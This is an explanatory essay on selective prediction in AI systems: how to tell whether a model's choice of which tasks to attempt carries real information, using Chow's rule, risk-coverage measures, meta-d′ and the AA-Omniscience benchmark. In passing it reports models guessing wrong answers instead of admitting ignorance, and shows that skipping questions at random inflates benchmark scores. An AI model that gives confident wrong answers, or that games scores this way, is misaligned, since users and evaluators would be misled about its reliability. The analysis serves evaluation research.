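# Does an AI System's Choice of Which Tasks to Attempt Carry Real Information?

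## What would it mean for a choice of tasks to carry information?

Selective prediction is the part of machine learning that studies systems that may leave some inputs unanswered. A language model can reply that it does not know, and a coding agent, which is a model that uses tools to work through a job in many steps, can turn the job down. In both cases, the system sorts tasks into those it attempts and those it declines. Whether that sorting indicates what the system can do depends on how well it would have done on the tasks it declined, and observers normally never see this.

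Suppose two systems are given the same 1,000 tasks. Each system attempts 500 of them and completes 450, a success rate of 90%. Someone then makes each system attempt the 500 tasks it declined (a forced attempt).

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 500 | 500 |
| Completed, of those attempted | 450 | 450 |
| Completed, of those first declined | 150 | 450 |
| Completed, of all 1,000 | 600 | 900 |

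The first system chose the tasks it was better at. The second would have done equally well on the tasks it left, so its choices were no better than random.

This table illustrates most of the basic terms. Coverage is the share of tasks that a system attempts, which is 50% for both systems. Selective accuracy is the success rate on attempted tasks, which is 90% for both. Selective risk is one minus selective accuracy, or 10%. The systems differ in base skill, the share of all tasks that a system completes when it must attempt every one, which is 60% for the first and 90% for the second. They also differ in selection skill, which is how well a system's choice separates the tasks it would complete from those it would fail, regardless of how many it can complete. The first system has a good deal of selection skill and the second has none. The second is still the better worker, and a sensible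 owner would tell it to attempt everything.

In this setting, "carrying information" has a fairly plain meaning. An observer who knows only the first system's base skill gives it a 60% chance on any task. If the system accepts the task, the observer should move to 90%, and if it declines, to 30%. For the second system the right figure is 90% before the choice and 90% after it, whichever way the choice goes. (A system that did worse on the tasks it took would be informative too, though its owner would have to read its choices backwards.)

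People who give work to an AI system can rarely check every result. If the system's choice of tasks is informative, it helps them decide which results to check and which tasks to give to someone else. If the choice is uninformative, a task the system accepts is no more likely to be done correctly than any other, and people may check it less because the system accepted it.

The vocabulary comes from research on classifiers, programs that put each input into one of several classes. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the term "selective classification" for what engineers had called classification with a reject option. They described a risk-coverage trade-off, in which a system answers fewer inputs to gain accuracy. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) represents such a system as a pair of functions, one that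 produces answers and one that outputs 1 for "answer" or 0 for "abstain". Researchers now use the same pair for language models, as in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* by Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026).

The standard measures have a gap that affects both systems above. Selective risk counts only the accepted tasks, so, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) remark in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a classifier's predictions in the rejected region can be arbitrary without changing the score. This doesn't matter to an engineer who wants few errors among the answers that go out, but it is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether the choice carried information.

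### Chow's rule

The usual rule for when a system should attempt a task goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who in 1957 described an optimal machine for recognising characters. It had one channel for each character and one more for rejection. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the optimal rejection rule, which is to reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading is below a threshold. The paper also gave a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

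How likely is enough depends on the stakes. Let a success bring a gain B, let a failure bring a loss L, and let declining bring nothing. If the probability of success is p, an attempt is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero exactly when

p > L / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the confidence below which the system declines. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good (L = B), the threshold is 0.5, and the system should attempt any task it is more likely than not to complete. If a failure does nine times as much harm (L = 9B), the threshold is 0.9, because one failure cancels the benefit of nine successes.

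*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) expresses the same rule in terms of costs, as the ratio (reject − correct) / (error − correct). If a correct result costs −B, a rejection costs zero and an error costs L, the ratio is B / (B + L). This is the largest chance of failure worth accepting, so the chance of success must be at least L / (B + L).

The rule applies to each task separately, so a system can meet the threshold on average and still break the rule. At nine-to-one stakes, the two systems from the opening would each gain 450B from their successes and lose 450B from their 50 failures, for a net of zero. Their selective accuracy of 90% equals the threshold of 0.9. But if the 500 accepted tasks were a mixture, some with a 99% chance of success and some with a 70% chance, each of the 70% tasks had a negative expected value, and the system should have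 declined them.

Declining rarely has a value of zero. If it has a positive value D, because a colleague or a stronger model will then do the job, the threshold rises to (L + D) / (B + L). With L = B and a fallback worth half of B, that takes it from 0.5 to 0.75. If declining does damage, for example through delay, D is negative and the threshold falls. The same system should therefore accept different jobs from owners with different stakes, and one cannot assess its judgement from how often it declines without knowing those stakes.

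### Ranking tasks and setting a threshold

Chow's rule takes the probability p as given. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The objection is right, but *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same choice. Even a large error in the estimate therefore does no harm unless it moves the estimate across the threshold.

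This is why Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, treat the usual design as two separate decisions. The developer picks a confidence score, and then picks the value of that score below which the system declines. They add that the score often needs only to put the cases in the right order. Franc and colleagues proved the stronger result that the same strategy solves three versions of the problem. The developer can set a penalty for declining, cap the selective risk and attempt as much as possible, or fix a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. In each version, the best strategy ranks the inputs by their risk of error, accepts those below a cutoff, and rejects those above it. The goal determines only where the cutoff falls and what to do with cases that lie exactly on it.

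Two measures of confidence correspond roughly to these two decisions. Discrimination, which concerns the order, is the probability that a randomly chosen success was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Researchers usually report it as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a system states confidence of 0.8 and 0.6 for two tasks that it completes, and 0.7 and 0.3 for two that it fails. The success has the higher confidence in three of the four success-failure pairs, so discrimination is 0.75.

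Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. A calibrated system completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Overconfidence is the mean predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. A system that expects to complete 80% of its tasks but completes 60% is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A system can have either property without the other. If the second system in the opening stated 90% for every task, it would be perfectly calibrated but have a discrimination of 0.5. If a system that ranks tasks well halved every probability it stated, it would become badly calibrated, but its discrimination would stay the same because the order of the tasks wouldn't change.

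Two more systems, each with a base skill of 60% on 1,000 tasks, show how this affects the outcome. The first ranks the tasks perfectly, placing all 600 it can do above all 400 it cannot. But its threshold is far too low, so it attempts 900 tasks, completing 600 and failing 300. The second cannot tell the tasks apart, so it gives each one a 60% chance of success, and it follows Chow's rule exactly.

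When L = B, the perfect ranker gains 300B. The other system attempts everything, since 0.6 is above the break-even point of 0.5, and gains 600B − 400B = 200B. When L = 9B and the ranker still attempts its 900 tasks, it loses 2,100B. The other system now declines everything and breaks even. So a system with no selection skill can do better than a perfect ranker if its threshold is sensible and the ranker's is not.

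A badly placed cut is easier to fix than poor ranking. An owner who can see the ranker's confidence scores can move the cut, and the system would then make 600B at either level of stakes. Moving the cut would not help the other system, because any subset it picks has a success rate of about 60%. Good ranking is therefore harder to get, which is why selection skill should be kept separate from how often a system declines. However, many systems show only a yes or a no, so their owner sees the ranking at a single cut and cannot tell how good it is elsewhere.

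How often a system attempts tasks can also mislead, because a system can attempt the right number of tasks and still choose the wrong ones. If a system with a base skill of 60% picks 600 of 1,000 tasks at random, it will on average fail 240 of them and skip 240 others that it could have done. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*.

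A single threshold also works as intended only if a given confidence means the same thing for every sort of task. Salem and colleagues describe how a threshold that holds the average error rate to 10% on an even mix of easy and hard questions may leave most of the errors among the hard ones, so that a user who asks mainly hard questions gets an error rate well above 10%. Developers can set separate thresholds for different groups of tasks. Hendrickx and colleagues note that this takes more data, and that developers can instead recalibrate the confidence scores so that one threshold works for every group.

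### Abstention, deferral and refusal

An AI system can decline a task in several ways. Abstention is giving no answer to a question, as when a model replies that it does not know where an obscure painter was born. Deferral is passing a task to a named alternative, such as a person or another model. Refusal is saying that one will not or cannot do a task, for whatever reason.

The literature does not distinguish between these terms. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as "the refusal to answer a query", and they include replies withheld because of potential harm. In their framework, a model should abstain when the question has no good answer, when the model is not confident enough in its own answer, or when answering would conflict with human values. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, also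 counts both "I don't know" and a reply that points out what is wrong with the question as abstentions.

For selection skill, the reason for a refusal matters more than its wording. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of requests that illustrate this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One template is a request for help finding a certain person's phone number. If the person is fictional, there is no number to find. If the person is real and the number private, the model should not help, whether or not it could. The two replies may look much alike, but only the first depends on the model's abilities. An observer who counted both as signs of inability would underrate the model, especially on the subjects where its developer had set the strictest rules.

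Some replies fall between attempting a question and declining it. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, in which a model says that it cannot answer and then suggests what the answer might be. Anyone who scores a test has to decide whether to count such a reply as an attempt.

### Before the attempt or after it

A system can turn a task down before starting, or it can do the work and then withhold the result. On a quiz, the two look the same from outside because no answer appears in either case. The difference matters on a long job, where an agent that works for six hours and then reports low confidence in its result has already used the time and computing power, and may have changed files.

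The system also has less to go on before an attempt, when it has only the task, than afterwards, when it has a draft it can reread or test. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the same contrast in older systems. A separate filter placed in front of the predictor avoids running it on rejected inputs, but the filter has no information about where the predictor goes wrong, so designers mostly use it to catch inputs unlike anything in the training data. A filter placed behind the predictor can also catch inputs that resemble the training data but for which the predictor rates two answers as about equally likely.

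A further difficulty is that language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. "The tasks it would complete" is then shorthand for its probability of success on each task. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowing When to Quit* that the prompt alone often gives little information about which line of reasoning a model will take, or where that reasoning might fail. They propose that the system keep estimating its chance of success as it works and stop once the estimate falls below the value of the fallback. They prove that with perfect estimates this does at least as well as deciding from the prompt alone. But real estimates are imperfect, and a system that stops halfway has still done half the work.

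In-advance confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that it will complete a task it has not yet started. Yang and colleagues study a model that must either take on a question or hand it to a stronger system before producing any candidate answer. Anyone deciding whether to give a system a job needs the estimate before work starts. A good record of withholding bad answers is weak evidence that the same system would have turned down the right jobs, because it judges those answers after producing them.

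## How can selection skill be measured apart from base skill?

The most direct method is the forced attempt, in which a tester makes a system attempt the tasks it declined. Suppose two systems, A and B, each attempt 60 of 100 tasks and decline the rest.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, of the 60 attempted | 36 | 48 |
| Completed, of the 40 first declined | 14 | 32 |
| Base skill | 50% | 80% |
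| Selective accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Selective accuracy with perfect picking | 83% | 100% |

System A completes 60% of the tasks it takes and would complete 35% of those it leaves, so its choice carries information. System B has more base skill, but it would do equally well on both groups, so its choice carries none.

A little algebra separates the two skills exactly. Selective accuracy is the share of all tasks that the system both attempts and completes, divided by coverage. The covariance between attempting and succeeding, which measures how far the two go together, is that same share minus the product of coverage and base skill. Combining the two definitions gives

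selective accuracy = base skill + Cov(attempt, success) / coverage.

For A, the share is 0.36 and the product is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the covariance is 0.06. Dividing it by 0.6 gives the 10 points by which A's selective accuracy exceeds its base skill. For B, the share and the product are both 0.48, so the second term is zero.

The second term also equals (1 − coverage) × (success rate on attempted tasks − success rate on declined tasks). For A, that is 0.4 × 25 points, or 10 points again. The gain therefore depends on the share of tasks a system declines. A system that declines 5% of its tasks cannot raise its selective accuracy by more than 5 points, however well it picks.

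A 10-point gain should be judged against the largest gain possible. A can complete 50 of the 100 tasks and attempts 60. Perfect selection would include all 50, for a selective accuracy of 83%, while random selection would average 50%. A therefore gains 10 of the 33 points available, or 30%. B gains none of the 20 points available to it.

Mutual information measures the same thing in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Before A chooses, it has a 50% chance of succeeding on a task, so the uncertainty is one bit. Afterwards, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits if A accepted the task and 0.93 bits if A declined it, which averages to 0.96. A's choice removes about 0.04 bits of uncertainty, and B's removes none. A perfect picker in A's position would remove 0.61 bits, so A reaches only 7% of the maximum in bits, against 30% in accuracy points. Both figures are correct, but mutual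 information grows roughly with the square of a weak relationship, which makes modest selection skill look tiny.

With 100 tasks, these figures are rough. The 25-point difference between A's accepted and declined tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. B's difference of zero has a margin of about 16 points, so this test can't establish that B's choices carry no information.

A forced attempt also has to be a real attempt, because refusals can make it impossible to tell whether the system has selection skill. Suppose A refused ten of the 40 declined tasks a second time, and its 14 successes came from the other 30. If it would have failed all ten, its success rate on declined tasks is 35%, as before. If it would have completed all ten, the rate is 60%, the same as on the tasks it accepted, and the results are no longer evidence of selection skill.

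In *When Does a Skill Add Value?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to study when an agent should use a "skill", meaning a written procedure supplied for a type of task. They ran every task with and without the skill, so they knew the result of both options. They then compared their selection rule with a random rule that used the skill equally often. Their rule had the higher success rate in all 15 combinations of five benchmarks and three agents, by 4.3 percentage points on average.

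The random rule makes this a test of selection, because a comparison with never using the skill would have credited the tested rule with gains that came merely from using the skill more. However, most of the advantage came from choosing between groups of tasks, and much less came from choosing within a group. When the agents decided for themselves, they used the skill on over 91% of tasks in 14 of the 15 combinations, so their choices there differed little from always using it.

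### Exams that let students choose

Educational testers were using forced attempts with people in the early 1990s. Some exams let students choose which questions to answer, so two students who choose differently in effect take different exams. To compare their marks fairly, an examiner needs to know how each would have done on the questions they skipped.

In *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) had 213 high school students who had taken the Advanced Placement chemistry exam choose among several multiple-choice questions and then answer all of them. This supplied the normally missing answers to the questions students didn't choose. The researchers concluded that a test can offer a choice and still be fair only when the choice is unnecessary. If students' choices depend on what they know, their marks on the chosen questions are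 a poor guide to how they would do on the rest, but if the choices don't depend on it, students gain nothing by choosing.

*Choice Among Essay Topics* (Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang, 1996) measured how well history students choose by comparing each student's score on a preferred essay topic with their score on another. Preferred topics scored about a third of a standard deviation higher, so the choices did carry information. But 32% of the students in US history and 29% in European history scored higher on the topic they had not preferred. Random choice would have picked the lower-scoring topic a little under half the time, since some scores would tie. Some of the students who scored lower on their preferred topic had probably still chosen well, because essay marks vary with the marker and the day.

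In people, the two skills seem to go together. *Item response models for examinee-selected items* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2012) found in data from a college entrance exam that more able candidates generally chose their questions better. *Choosing* (Thissen and Wainer, 1992) proposed scoring a test only by which questions a student picks, and argued that this may be as reliable as marking the answers, which would require choice and ability to be closely linked. If language models had the same link, a tester could hardly tell a model that picks well from one that knows more, unless the measure took base skill into account.

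### Risk–coverage curves and the perfect ordering

A yes-or-no choice shows how well a system selects at only one level of coverage. If the system also gives each task a confidence score, a tester can measure selection at every level. Most research on classifiers works this way. The classifier answers every input and the researcher applies a threshold afterwards, so there is no need to force it to attempt tasks it would decline. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold loosens gives a risk–coverage curve. The curve is flat if the scores rank tasks at random, and starts near zero and climbs if they rank tasks well. Either way, it ends at one minus the base skill, because at full coverage the system attempts every task.

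*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with a perfect-ordering bound, the selective accuracy of a system that ranks every task it can do above every task it can't. For base skill a and coverage c, the bound is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. System A's 83% is this bound with a = 0.5 and c = 0.6. The paper calls the distance between the bound and the actual selective accuracy the selective-classification gap.

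The gap depends on base skill as well as selection skill. B has no selection skill, yet its gap is 20 points, smaller than A's 23. B fails only a fifth of its tasks, so at 60% coverage even random picking leaves it 20 points short of perfect. Random picking would leave A 33 points short. A fair comparison therefore measures each system's gap against that of a random picker with the same base skill.

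A gap does not always mean that the system chose badly. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of success on every task. At half coverage, the bound is 100%, but no picker could average above 50%, because no task is more likely to succeed than any other. Rabanser and Papernot prove that the measured gap is, with high probability, no larger than the sum of five terms. Bayes noise comes from inputs that do not settle the right answer, so even the best possible classifier would miss some. Approximation error arises when the model is too limited to learn the best rule. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong tasks. It equals the average chance of success on the tasks the system should have accepted at that coverage, minus the average chance on those it did accept. Statistical noise comes from the limited size of the test set. The last term covers imperfect training and any difference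 between the training data and the data the system meets later.

Ranking error is the term that corresponds to selection skill. But the result is an upper bound, so the terms may add up to more than the gap, and we can't say what percentage of the gap comes from ranking error. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms also interact. For instance, a larger model often has both less approximation error and less ranking error.

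Their analysis also explains why recalibration does so little for selection. If a developer rescales the confidence scores without changing their order, the system accepts the same tasks at each level of coverage, so the gap doesn't change. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With more than two possible answers, this can change how some inputs rank, because the highest probability depends on all the raw scores, but the effect is small.

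On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed how the examples were ranked by confidence. They saw the same pattern in a small version of Google's language model Gemma 3. They also describe training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model identifies them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can still be improved.

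### One number for the whole curve

Researchers usually compare systems across all thresholds using the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better, but it depends heavily on base skill. A random picker with a base skill of 90% has an AURC of 0.10, while a perfect picker with a base skill of 50% has an AURC of 0.15, so the random picker scores better.

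A common correction subtracts the area that a perfect picker with the same base skill would have. The remainder, called the excess area, is the selective-classification gap averaged over all levels of coverage. It still depends on base skill, because for a random picker it equals −a ln a, where a is base skill. That is 0.35 at a base skill of 50% and 0.09 at 90%.

Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3 with 4 billion and with 12 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Base skill was 59.6% for the smaller model and 74.5% for the larger, and they correctly report that the larger model had the smaller excess area, 0.082 against 0.107. But a random picker's excess area would also have fallen over the same rise in base skill, from 0.31 to 0.22. The smaller model's excess is 35% of the random picker's, and the larger model's is 37%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science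 questions, the share is about 35% for both models. So the larger model knew more, but there is no sign here that its confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, also object that the area gives too much weight to failures at high confidence. Suppose one system gives 20 answers and gets three wrong: the one it was most confident about and the two it was least confident about. Another also gives 20 answers and gets four wrong, which it ranked 11th to 14th. The first system has the higher base skill (85% against 80%) and the better discrimination (0.667 against 0.625). Yet its area is clearly worse (0.19 against 0.11, where lower is better) because its most confident answer was wrong. That failure makes the selective risk 100% when the threshold admits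 one answer and 50% when it admits two, and the average includes all of these high values.

Traub and colleagues found such a reversal in practice on CIFAR-10, another set of small images. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than a rival, but the rival still had the better area. A few confident failures, out of 446 in all, caused the reversal, and their images were highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

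Their alternative starts from the share of *all* tasks that a system both attempts and fails, which is selective risk multiplied by coverage. They call this generalised risk. A lone confident failure now counts as one task in 20, however few tasks the system has accepted. Averaging generalised risk over all levels of coverage gives the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk–coverage curve), which has a simple closed form. With acc for base skill,

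AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

The first term is the penalty for ranking failures above successes, and the second is what a perfect picker would score. AUGRC is also half the probability that, on two tasks drawn at random, the system fails both or fails only the one it was more confident about. It always improves when either skill improves and the other stays the same. In the example with 20 answers, the first system scores 0.054 and the second 0.080, which is the right order.

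Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets. Replacing the older area with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets. An owner who will only ever act on a system's most confident answers may still want to weight failures among those answers heavily. It then makes more sense to look at that part of the curve than at an average over all of it, and Traub and colleagues suggest using a partial AUGRC.

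AUGRC is a good measure for choosing between whole systems, but it does not isolate selection skill. If accepted tasks count as high confidence, declined tasks as low, and ties as half, System A has a discrimination of 0.62 and System B has 0.5. B is better at the tasks themselves, so it rightly has the better AUGRC score (0.10 against 0.22, where lower is better). Even the first term alone is lower for B (0.080 against 0.095), because B has fewer failures to misplace. Discrimination is the better measure of how well a system picks tasks.

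### Why discrimination still depends on base skill

Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers have long known that a system that is better at a task also has more information for judging its answers. Discrimination can therefore depend on base skill, even though a random picker scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1 at any level of base skill. Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that most studies of language models have overlooked this dependence.

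The argument comes from signal detection theory. For a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, the theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence. Over many sentences, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for positive sentences and one for negative. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′. The observer answers "positive" when the evidence lies on one side of a cutoff, and the further the evidence is from the cutoff, the more confident the observer is. Psychologists call deciding about the sentence a type 1 judgement, and deciding whether one's own answer was right a type 2 judgement.

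When the curves are far apart, correct answers tend to lie well away from the cutoff and mistakes cluster close to it, so confidence separates the two easily. With equal bell curves and a cutoff halfway between them, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 answers 69% of cases correctly and has a discrimination of about 0.66. With a d′ of 2, the figures are 84% and about 0.80. Both observers use all the evidence they have, so the second has higher discrimination because its evidence is clearer, not because it is better at judging itself.

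To correct for this, psychologists use meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. They then divide meta-d′ by the real d′. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answer, and a lower ratio means that they leave some of it out. Both observers above have a ratio of 1.

Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers each. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale. Each model did 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others. All the ratios were above 0.5 and below 1, so the models' confidence was informative on every task but never reflected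 all the available evidence.

The results for the deleted "the" show why the correction matters. GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. Its ratio was also higher, but Servajean and Servajean judged that difference too uncertain to count as practically meaningful. GPT-5 was much better at the task, but it is unclear whether it was any better at judging its own answers. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that the ratio relies on the assumptions of signal detection theory, and that recent work has challenged the view that it is fully independent of d′ and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

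### Measuring it on open questions

A larger limitation is that meta-d′ needs a choice between two alternatives. A model asked who wrote a certain novel can give any name, so there aren't two bell curves from which to compute d′. Researchers can treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, but they then compute d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of correctness against confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that this pushes their ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of the paper used the method this way.

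The replacement is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, divided by the total uncertainty about correctness. It is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if confidence fully determines whether the answer is right. It doesn't rely on bell curves and works for any kind of question. System A would score about 0.04, and System B would score 0. In small samples the estimate is too high because chance patterns get counted as information. With 100 tasks, random choices would give an estimate of about 0.007 bits of mutual information on average. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence scores 2,000 times and subtracting the information that appears by chance.

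The study covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability a model gave to the pieces of text in its answer. The models had no option to decline a question. The study therefore measures how well a threshold on this score could select among finished answers, but it doesn't show whether the models themselves would choose well.

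In the first two versions of the paper, an automatic scorer accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or closely. It often marked a correct answer wrong when the name appeared inside a longer sentence. Cacioli checked the scorer against 1,200 human judgements and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The third version accepts any answer that contains a listed name. The table gives the TriviaQA results at a temperature of 1.0 before and after this correction.

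| Model | Base skill, before | Base skill, after | Normalised information, before | Normalised information, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

After the correction, Cacioli withdrew the second version's claim that the less a model knew, the more informative its confidence was. That pattern would have been the reverse of the one in students. In the second version, the four models ranked in exactly opposite orders on the two measures, a rank correlation of −1.00. The corrected correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. Most of the change came from Mistral, the most verbose of the four, whose base skill had been underestimated by 13 points.

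The corrected scorer still makes errors. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18% of the answers it rejected were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. The paper still calls Gemma-2 the least informative model on both sets of questions, but Mistral is lower in the corrected figures for Natural Questions, at 0.085 against 0.108. The twofold difference between the top and bottom models on TriviaQA is harder to attribute to scoring error, because both models' figures barely changed after the correction.

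Cacioli also tested the measure's practical use by accepting only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence. Accuracy rose by 26.3 points for Llama-3-Base, 24.4 for Llama-3-Instruct and 17.4 for Gemma-2. The four models ranked in the same order by accuracy gain as by normalised information, a match that would happen by chance one time in 24. Discrimination also ranked them in that order, so the more elaborate measure did not change the conclusion here.

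The raw gains have the same weakness as the raw gap, because the models had different amounts of room to improve. At half coverage, perfect selection would have added 47.8 points for Llama-3-Base and 41.6 for Llama-3-Instruct. Llama-3-Base achieved 55% of its possible gain and Llama-3-Instruct 59%, which reverses their order. Gemma-2 achieved 47% and stays last of the three. A claim that one model selects better than another should probably hold on more than one of these scales before anyone relies on it.

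A model's confidence can also be much more informative on some subjects than on others. Gemma-2's confidence carried more than three times as much normalised information on popular culture as on science and technology (0.275 against 0.079), the weakest subject for all four models.

Varying the temperature gives the best evidence that selection skill and base skill can change separately, because it compares each model with itself. As the temperature rose, all four models got fewer answers right. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, normalised information stayed within a range of 0.03 for three of them. For Llama-3-Base it varied by 0.10, and the model's confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

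## Do models answer the questions they know and skip the rest?

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, lets models skip questions, which Cacioli's study did not. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). One question is which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Each question is meant to have a single short answer, so a model should have no reason to skip one as unanswerable.

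The models answer from memory, without search tools, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that says "I don't know" and then suggests two names counts as not attempted, even if one is right.

The benchmark reports three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it skipped. The index is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, and a skipped question counts as zero. Under Chow's rule, a model therefore gets the highest expected index by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

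At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate (39% against 36%) but scored lower because they guessed more often when they didn't know the answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that skipped every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Artificial Analysis later recorded a top score of 33 on this question set, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

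In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones and revises faulty ones. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Most models score lower on it than on the first version. The index is now called the net score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, while Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

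The three scores do not include coverage or selective accuracy, but readers can calculate both from any two of the scores if they ignore partially correct answers.

| Model | Question set | Index | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 4.8 | 36% | 48% | 67% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 46 | 68% | 69% | 90% | 76% |
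| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 54 | 59% | 11% | 63% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also answers 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 5% for Carbon. Argon has a low hallucination rate, but it also skips many questions. Its net score is at most 46, so it can have given full answers, right or wrong, to at most about half the questions.

### What random skipping does to the scores

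None of the three scores measures selection skill, and a model can look far more reliable on the index and the hallucination rate by skipping questions at random. Suppose a model with a base skill of 40% attempts 100 questions. It gets 40 right and 60 wrong, for an index of −20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it instead skips half the questions at random, it gets 20 right and 30 wrong. Its index rises to −10, and its hallucination rate falls to 30/80, or 37.5%.

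For a model with base skill a that attempts a share k of the questions at random, the index is 100k(2a − 1). Random skipping therefore moves the index towards zero, raising it for a model with a base skill below 50% and lowering it for one above 50%. It always lowers the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis also includes both measures in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy can add up to 10 points and one minus the hallucination rate up to 5. The same random skipping raises the model's combined points from these two measures from 4.0 to 5.1.

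At these stakes, a model that is usually wrong should decline to answer, so the higher index is not a mistake in itself. But the gain comes from answering less often, and an owner could get it just as well by discarding half the answers.

Earlier tests such as SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, report selective accuracy, the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. Random skipping doesn't change this number (it stays at 40% in the example). SimpleQA also reports an F-score, the harmonic mean of selective and overall accuracy, which falls from 40% to 27% when the model skips at random. Jackson and colleagues preferred an index that penalises wrong answers outright. But none of these measures can separate the two skills.

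The three published scores for the model in the example can't show whether its choice carried information, because they would be the same however well it could answer the 50 questions it skipped. If it gets 20 of those right when made to answer them, its choice carried no information. If it gets 5 right, its accuracy across all the questions is only 25%, and it is four times as accurate on the questions it chose as on the ones it skipped.

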